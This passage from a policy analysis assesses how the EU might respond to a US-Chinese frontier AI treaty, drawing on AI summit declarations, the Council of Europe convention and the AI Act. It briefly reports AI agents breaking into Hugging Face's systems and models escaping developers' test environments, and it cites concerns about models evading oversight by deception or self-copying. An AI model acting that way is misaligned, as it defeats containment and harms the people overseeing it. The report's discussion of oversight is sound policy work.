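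The EU could not easily object to such an exemption in principle, because the AI Act has one too, but it could ask for a narrow one. A treaty might exempt a government's use of a model but still require the company that trains the model to test and contain it. MIRI's draft goes further by applying its ban equally to every party, including the United States and China. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting that.

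### If it freezes their lead

European leaders may worry most about a text that keeps Europe behind. Luxembourg's prime minister told a Commission forum in May that Europe "is not destined to be third", and *An AI of Europe, by Europe, for Europe* (Frieden, 2026) calls on it to lead. Von der Leyen sounded less relaxed on 30 November than she had in September. She said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and needed to speed up, and that if it had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. TRT Haber adds that she cited Washington's restrictions in June and a Chinese proposal in October to control exports of model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. When a journalist asked whether her focus on a few industries meant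 that Europe was giving up on advanced general-purpose models, she answered that these industries were a first stage and that the scope could widen.

A treaty would not necessarily preserve the American and Chinese lead. If it capped training at the same level for everyone, the leaders would reach the cap first and have to stop, and others could catch up, so Europe might gain. But the treaty would shut European developers out if it licensed only companies that already build frontier models, or let its founders decide who may own advanced chips.

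Supporters of joining can also point out that Europe is already behind without any treaty, and that it can still benefit from using AI. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. In August she claimed they were adopting it at a similar pace to their American competitors (The National, 2026).

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, gives a reason not to rely on this too much. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models, but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in applied AI. She argued that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. If she is right, a treaty that kept Europeans from training advanced models would eventually hurt the industries that von der Leyen wants to promote. It would also make it harder for the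 EU to test American and Chinese models itself, and so to tell whether the founders were keeping their agreement.

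## The case for drafting first with other states

Europe could agree terms with other governments now, before the United States and China have drafted anything, and bargain from those terms later instead of waiting to join or refuse a finished text. A request for changes would carry more weight if twenty governments made it together. Groups of governments have issued two declarations on frontier AI since September 2026, and Britain wants a wider agreement in 2027. No signatory has publicly described this work as preparation for a US-Chinese treaty, so that purpose is an inference.

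Drafting first has a clear advantage over waiting if the United States and China never reach a deal, which looks like the more likely outcome for now. Countries that had agreed on common tests and incident reports could still use them.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Dutch government published it the next day. The signatories make three demands:

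- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

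Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 countries for the version on the Dutch government's website. The extra one may be Finland counted twice, because both its president and prime minister signed.

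The signatories include German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, along with leaders or ministers from Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other 19.

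The Call is also far from a treaty draft. It is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds at which states would have to act. The first drafter's influence comes from settling these details, which the signatories have yet to negotiate among themselves.

### What the EU asked for in Geneva

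The EU had been more cautious two months earlier. On 6–7 July, all UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's technology department, spoke there for the EU and its member states. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published his full statement as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

Viola wanted governments to base their decisions on the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and he called the panel's freedom from outside pressure critical. He asked for companies, researchers and civil society to have a real part in the discussions. He also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information promptly and preparing for emergencies across borders. He offered to share the EU's experience of regulating AI, but did not ask for a treaty,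 mandatory testing or a new institution.

A statement on behalf of 27 governments usually contains only what none of them opposes, so the Geneva text may be a better guide than the Call to what the EU as a whole would support. But the attack on Hugging Face, which became public later in July, may have changed some minds. The member states have not since issued a joint position that would settle the matter.

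Some EU countries want to go faster. In July the Dutch government adopted a strategy of building coalitions on AI with like-minded countries, according to Government.nl's *Dutch Government Launches International AI Strategy* (2026). In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten called for a group of European countries to speed up work on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). Such a group could draft rules more quickly than the EU, though it could not bargain for the EU.

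### France's attempt in the G7

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and tried to start with a smaller group that included the United States. The idea seemed to have American support at the Évian summit in June. Médias24's *Sam Altman (OpenAI) au G7* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public affairs, told journalists at the summit that Washington favoured a shared forum that might eventually set safety standards. Lehane was speaking as a company executive, and the US government did not act on what he described.

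The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win support for a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate in early November that the effort had failed. The United States was not ready to join the other six countries in a statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico report, adds that a White House official called the proposal vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry. After the October meeting, France could publish only its own summary, which mentioned the possible group but which not every member had approved.

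Le Hénanff proposed to resume the talks in December. No result was public in the first days of the month.

Washington refused even though testing and incidents are also on Bessent's agenda for the dialogue with China. The Trump administration may object less to these subjects than to discussing them in a group where it has one voice among seven. If so, a better European draft would not help much unless Europe also found a forum that Washington would accept.

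### The Paris declaration

Five days after Le Hénanff's hearing, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, some by video, and produced a text without American agreement, although Bessent took part. The UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also took part, but the French presidency's list of participants, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), includes no EU institution.

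The result, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed than the Call. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They say they want to classify incidents in the same way and promptly share information about serious ones. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise would add to the AI Act, which hardly covers internal use.

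The Dutch government's copy of the Paris text lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories. An earlier Canadian list of six, in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), lacked Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but Canada said it would update the list as others joined. France, Japan and the UK, three important countries missing from the Call, therefore signed in Paris. Germany, Spain and the Commission signed the Call but not the Paris text. Nine EU member states have signed at least one of the two texts, but only Finland and the Netherlands have signed both. Europe would have to choose a common text before it could bargain from one.

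The Paris promises are loose, too. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the governments agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. This flexibility would suit the EU if it wanted to keep the AI Act, but it leaves little common text to present to the United States and China.

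### Work with Canada and Britain

In September, von der Leyen named Canada and the UK as the partners for work on evaluation and verification. Evaluation means finding out what a model can do. Verification means checking that a developer or a government is keeping its promises, for example by confirming how much computing power a company used for training. The EU does not appear to have published an agreement on this with either country. The closest document is between the UK and one member state. UK AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* records that the two governments will collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

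These countries may be able to contribute most on verification. The United States and China distrust each other's inspectors, and neither would want to expose its companies' secrets. If Europeans, Canadians and Britons developed a method that confirmed compliance without revealing much else, the two powers might use it even if they ignored the declarations those countries had signed. No such method is ready for frontier AI, and American and Chinese companies would have to help test it.

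Canada also wants to work with its partners on access to AI. In June it announced a plan to help middle powers, countries with some influence but much less than the United States or China, develop an alternative to the largest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Carney said in Dublin that month that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". The signatories of the Call likewise want oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A joint text would therefore probably include requests for access as well as restraint from the two powers. Asking for access would attract more countries but make the text harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

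The British plan would instead involve both powers from the start. Prime Minister Andy Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in December and hopes for a "pact" on common AI standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says that few people know what form the pact would take. It says Burnham will probably begin with private talks and avoid any major move at the handover in Miami. One person familiar with the discussions described something like a coalition of the willing, and another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

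As a G20 member, the EU would have a seat in these negotiations. But so would the United States and China, and both would need to approve the pact. Burnham's officials would have to weaken the text until neither objected, or go ahead without one of them and lose the main advantage of using the G20. The Manchester meeting is also almost a year away, while Trump and Xi have been meeting every few weeks.

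### The N-2 problem

Alicia García Herrero's article in The Brussels Times suggests why Europe might need partners, though she does not offer it as a case for drafting first. She describes an "N-2 problem", where N-2 means every country except the United States and China. She places Europe "firmly" in that group, as a large economy far behind the two leaders in computing power and frontier models. Despite its instinct to influence regulation everywhere, Europe is left out of the discussions, even those about slowing down.

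Her argument depends on the two powers' incentives. A slowdown would handicap American companies if it applied only to them, and would preserve the American lead if it also bound China. China has strong reason to resist a joint slowdown because, she writes, its companies are catching up and it is adding electricity generating capacity much faster than the United States. It would be accepting a limit just as its advantages became clearer. Both governments prefer to continue developing AI, and neither asks other countries for permission.

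She fears that the two powers will manage their incidents between themselves, while Washington leads a club of allies, Beijing leads one for developing countries, and Brussels makes rules only for its own use. She says the September summit ignored the support that von der Leyen and eight member states gave to restraint. The Call is hard to judge by that result, since it had launched only days before. But her forecast of rival clubs is a real difficulty for anyone who wants the rest of the world to draft together. "N-2" describes what these countries lack, and the fact that Kenya, Japan and Germany are not leading AI powers does not mean they want the same things.

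### A text without the two leading powers

An obvious objection to drafting first with other states is that the text would not bind any country that matters. The history of arms control partly supports this objection. In 1997 Canada and other middle powers produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, and legal trade in mines almost ended. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia, which never joined. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has done worse, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, because the countries that would have to change their behaviour most would be outside the agreement.

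One reply is that the text could serve as a template. Schwab and colleagues found that few existing rules define what counts as failing a test, so if a group of countries agreed on pass marks, theirs would have few competitors. Companies could also sign on directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris declaration, although the US government did not.

This reply works better for some companies than for others. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories in Paris, nor is any Chinese developer. According to García Herrero, American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, fell from about 70% to closer to 30% in the year before she wrote, as cheap Chinese models took over. OpenRouter is only one service, but a template that only American and European companies follow would miss a good part of the market. The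 US government can also overrule American companies. When it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June, a promise to give independent evaluators access would presumably not have helped a European evaluator.

The other reply is that the text is a bargaining position, which can be useful even if the two powers dislike it. Much depends on what its supporters can offer or withhold, and on whether they stay together once Washington or Beijing makes some of them a better offer. American officials have already started to compete for support. At a G20 innovation meeting in September, they urged countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI regulation, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Beijing might be more receptive, since it says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and the Call proposes an institution for UN members. But China has also founded its own AI organisation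 and may see no need for another.

The template seems the more promising of the two uses, because neither government would have to concede anything to Europe. American and Chinese officials could take a definition of "serious incident" from a European draft without crediting it. Europe and its partners would first have to write that definition, and so far they have agreed only that they need one.

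Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks Europe should focus on enforcing the laws it has instead of seeking a global agreement. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that an agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about delay also applies to waiting for a US-Chinese treaty. The EU could enforce its law and negotiate at the same time, and its partners would have more reason to copy European rules if they had seen the Commission apply them to a frontier developer.

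## What the EU has signed at AI summits and in the Council of Europe

The EU's signatures are better evidence of what it will accept in a US-Chinese text than European politicians' speeches about sovereignty or restraint, which show what the politicians would like. Since 2023 the EU has endorsed a declaration at each of the four global AI summits. In May 2026 it ratified a binding convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. All of these texts are weaker than the AI Act. China signed three of the summit declarations but had no part in the convention.

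### The four summits

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India were the main hosts of the next three. None of the summit texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Document | What the signatories agreed | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and build their own policies to deal with them | Signed | Signed | Signed |
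| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science | To cooperate on safety research and make their rules compatible | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | To work on thresholds above which a frontier model would pose severe risks | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | To pursue shared priorities such as wider access, openness and sustainability | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
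| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | To take note of voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) commits them to study these risks together while each develops its own policies. They also recognised that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. This flexibility probably helped the EU, which was still negotiating the AI Act, and China, which had just introduced rules on generative AI, to sign the same declaration.

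In her speech there, von der Leyen also asked for testing standards that the whole world would accept, a procedure for reporting every significant incident, and an international alert system. Bessent's agenda with China covers some of the same topics, so the EU would find it hard to object to the subject of a US-Chinese text.

The two Seoul texts are more specific, and China signed neither. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the first on 21 May 2024, the same day that the Council gave the AI Act its final approval. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed the second the next day. Their concerns included models that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also recognised their growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models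 developed in their own countries.

The ministers also hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But the statement governments adopted in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds. The ministers also discussed frameworks for managing risk only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". Such a framework would leave out models that companies use only internally, much as the AI Act does.

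### Paris

France widened the summit agenda in February 2025 to include jobs, energy use, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries. The Paris statement issued that month has one short paragraph on trust and safety, in which the signatories praise the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there.

The copy of the Paris AI summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. All 27 EU member states and China signed. The United States and the UK did not, although according to ECFR the text did little more than acknowledge a need for cooperation on AI governance.

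National delegations in Brussels received a nearly final version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) three days before the summit opened. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The EU's record at these summits is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a treaty based on the Shenzhen understanding, which concerns military decisions.

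Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in his Paris speech, transcribed in *Remarks* (Vance, 2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he said had led some companies to block European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

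Vance wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he hoped European countries in particular would become more optimistic about the technology. He also said that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He did not name China but almost certainly meant it, since he mentioned subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Nineteen months later, his own administration opened a dialogue on AI with Beijing. If Washington ever asks Europe to join a text that China helped to write, European opponents could quote this speech.

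Von der Leyen answered mildly in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She then promised to cut red tape. Most of the speech was about computing power and money, including a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. Macron went further, saying Europe would simplify its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

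*How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (Birchard, 2025) described an EU that wanted to be known for more than regulation. Macron and von der Leyen were speaking to investors as well as governments, so they had reason to emphasise growth. But the Commission proposed softening the AI Act in November 2025, which suggests they meant what they said.

### New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit, hosted by India, the EU came closest to joining both the United States and China in accepting someone else's AI text. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave 88, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

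The EU seems to have changed little in the text, at least in the last stages of drafting. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that a working party of national officials received on 10 February. The final declaration differs from that draft by little more than corrections to grammar and spelling. European officials may have influenced earlier drafts. On 20 February the European Commission announced in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that Virkkunen would endorse the declaration for the EU. The declaration came out late the next day, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

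Endorsing the summit text did not oblige the EU to do anything. The signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The text does not mention catastrophic risk, testing before release or incident reports. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Fortune reports that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a path of their own, and that some left with mixed feelings.

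Several speakers in New Delhi treated the EU as an example to avoid, according to Antena 3 (2026), a Romanian broadcaster that relayed a Politico report. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said the EU should think more about innovation and less about governance and doomsday scenarios. He thought its law was unfriendly to entrepreneurs who wanted to build basic technology. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source group OpenUK, said the EU had hurt itself by regulating something it did not fully understand. India announced a system of minimal intervention. The Commission had no main speech, and its panels took place on the Friday afternoon, when many foreign guests were expected to have left.

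The European replies were cautious. Virkkunen declined to answer Krishnan in public. Macron told the summit that Europe was not blindly focused on regulation, which was a weak defence of the AI Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the American position rather isolated but conceded that countries differed in how much regulation they wanted. Amber Sinha, who runs the digital rights network EDRi, thought the EU might make progress with its voluntary guidance on how companies should assess risks, but saw little convergence beyond that.

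The declaration supports Krishnan's reading better than Benifei's, because 90 countries endorsed a text that relies on voluntary measures. But governments might write something stricter today, because the New Delhi summit took place before the Hugging Face attack, before the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models and before 20 countries called for mandatory testing.

Switzerland, which plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, has signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and the ministers' statement from Seoul. No draft for Geneva appears to be public yet. If the Swiss want to return to frontier safety, they will find it harder than India did to write a text that the EU, the United States and China would all sign.

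### How governments drafted the convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty sets general duties and leaves each party to decide how to carry them out. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency. They must also assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

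All 46 members of the Council of Europe, including every EU country, took part in drafting the treaty. So did the EU itself and 11 other non-members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* reports that 68 representatives of companies, universities, civil society and other international organisations also took part, but does not mention China.

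In November 2022 the Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU and asked it to keep the convention compatible with the AI Act. The Act was still a draft, so the Commission had to negotiate two sets of AI rules at once. It had a fairly clear interest in a convention that went no further than the Act, because one that did would have forced the EU to reopen its own law. A weaker convention would do little harm as long as it let parties adopt stricter rules.

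The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. According to press accounts of the closed talks, the United States wanted it to cover only public authorities, unless a country chose to extend it to companies. The UK, Canada, Israel and Japan were sympathetic. The Commission wanted companies to be covered, as they are under the AI Act. Civil society groups warned that an AI treaty would be worth little if it ignored the companies that develop AI.

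The negotiators agreed that every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not define these measures, so a government could presumably rely on existing law or even on voluntary commitments.

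The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows how three parties or signatories have used this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures. The EU will also apply the principles and obligations, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act and other relevant EU laws. The convention therefore requires nothing of a company that sells or uses AI in Europe beyond what EU law already requires.

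Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed the convention for the EU in Vilnius. Von der Leyen exaggerated when she said, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as quoted by Eunews. The convention has no category for models with systemic risk, no computing-power threshold and no fines, and the United States could have joined it without imposing anything like the AI Act on its developers. A separate clause lets EU members apply EU law among themselves.

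### What the convention leaves out

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not define national security, and no outside body decides whether a government has used the exemption honestly. The parties will meet in a conference to discuss how each carries out the convention, but the convention has no court that could overrule a party.

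The convention does not cover national defence. A government may choose to apply it to its intelligence services, but not to its armed forces.

The convention's exemption for research and development matters more for frontier AI. It covers work on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the training and internal testing of a frontier model would probably be exempt. A test in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, as in the Hugging Face attack, might not be exempt, but no government has had to decide.

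The convention therefore does little about the unreleased and self-improving models that worried von der Leyen in September. Its drafters were thinking mainly of people whom an AI system had treated unfairly, which is reasonable for a human rights treaty, but the convention cannot substitute for an agreement on frontier models. The EU's own AI Act exempts national security, and the EU has now accepted broad exemptions for security and research in a binding treaty too.

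### Who has ratified it

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). This completed the EU's own procedure, 20 months after Jourová signed. In late October the EU was still the only party that had ratified it. The Dutch list has 20 signatory states, including the UK, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU member state is on the list, because the EU joined for all of them.

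The convention was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification can count towards the five but not the three. At least four more are needed, and the treaty would take effect about three months after the last of them.

When the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped for quick ratifications and a "potentially global reach", according to Irish Tech News. A year later, Wahl counted 16 states that had signed. Only four more had signed by October 2026, all European countries with small AI industries: Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and North Macedonia.

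The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. It has not ratified, and the Trump administration does not seem to have said publicly whether it will. The Dutch list still includes the US signature, but a convention from a European human rights body is a fairly good example of the "globalist regulation" that Trump opposes.

China has not signed the convention and could not easily do so. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the value of extending their cooperation to other states that share their values (Council of Europe, 2024). A country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. To join, China would have to accept a text that others had already agreed, which many Europeans do not want to do themselves.

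### From these texts to a US-Chinese one

The EU has repeatedly accepted AI texts that are less demanding than its own law. It signed summit texts with both the United States and China at Bletchley and New Delhi, without China in Seoul, and without the United States in Paris. A Chinese signature would therefore probably not be enough to make the EU refuse a text.

However, none of these texts required the EU to change its law. A US-Chinese text that only set minimum standards might not either, but one that capped standards below the level of EU law would require the EU to weaken its law, which it has not yet done in any AI agreement.

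The Council of Europe convention is the only binding text the EU has signed at these venues, and the EU helped to write it. The Commission was taking part in the negotiations when the United States tried to exclude companies, and it could insist on a version compatible with the AI Act. It could not do that with a finished US-Chinese text. The EU has also never negotiated a binding AI agreement with China, so the convention is not evidence of how the two would settle a disagreement over issues such as inspections or the rights of people under surveillance.

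European officials may also remember that negotiators loosened the rules on private companies largely to keep American support, and that the United States has still not ratified the treaty. This is partly because the presidency changed hands, but the same could happen to the next agreement. The EU might reasonably ask the United States and China to ratify their own text first.

Rules written by the United States and China could copy the convention's solution and let each party choose how to deal with its companies. That would make it easy for the EU to join, but it would also let the United States and China decide how much to demand of their own developers, which would remove the EU's main reason for joining.

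## Where a US-Chinese text could conflict with the AI Act

A US-Chinese text would conflict with the AI Act in very few places unless it forbade stricter rules, in which case it would conflict with most of what the Act requires of frontier developers. The only way to test this is to compare the Act with a hypothetical text, clause by clause.

### What the Act requires of the most capable models

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the Act's category of "systemic risk". The model may have "high impact capabilities", which developers and regulators are supposed to identify with benchmarks and other technical tools. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also presumes that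 a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros.

The threshold has many critics. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to a new figure, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, but the July version still has 10²⁵.

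Developers of these models have four extra duties, listed in RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a private website. They must evaluate the model using standardised and up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU from the model's development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. Finally, they must secure the model against theft and misuse, according to the summary in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

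Most large developers follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that follows neither the Code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, under the rules reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

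Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the regulation, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the exclusion of AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells a model to the public does not escape the Act by also selling it to a defence ministry. The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and does not mention the general-purpose models underneath them, so it is less clear how it would apply to a model that a company trained only for an army.

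### Powers, fines and the first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled. The Commission says these powers are for cases where informal talks with a developer are not enough. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the summer's accidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

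Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for supplying misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of almost €30 billion could be fined up to €890 million, the amount the Commission demanded from Google in July under a different law. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

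The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Arab48, the recipients included Chinese companies, which the Commission did not name.

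On 6 November the AI Office wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Some reports in October had called the Commission's inquiries an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described investigations as something that could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have found an infringement or fined anyone under these rules.

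The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

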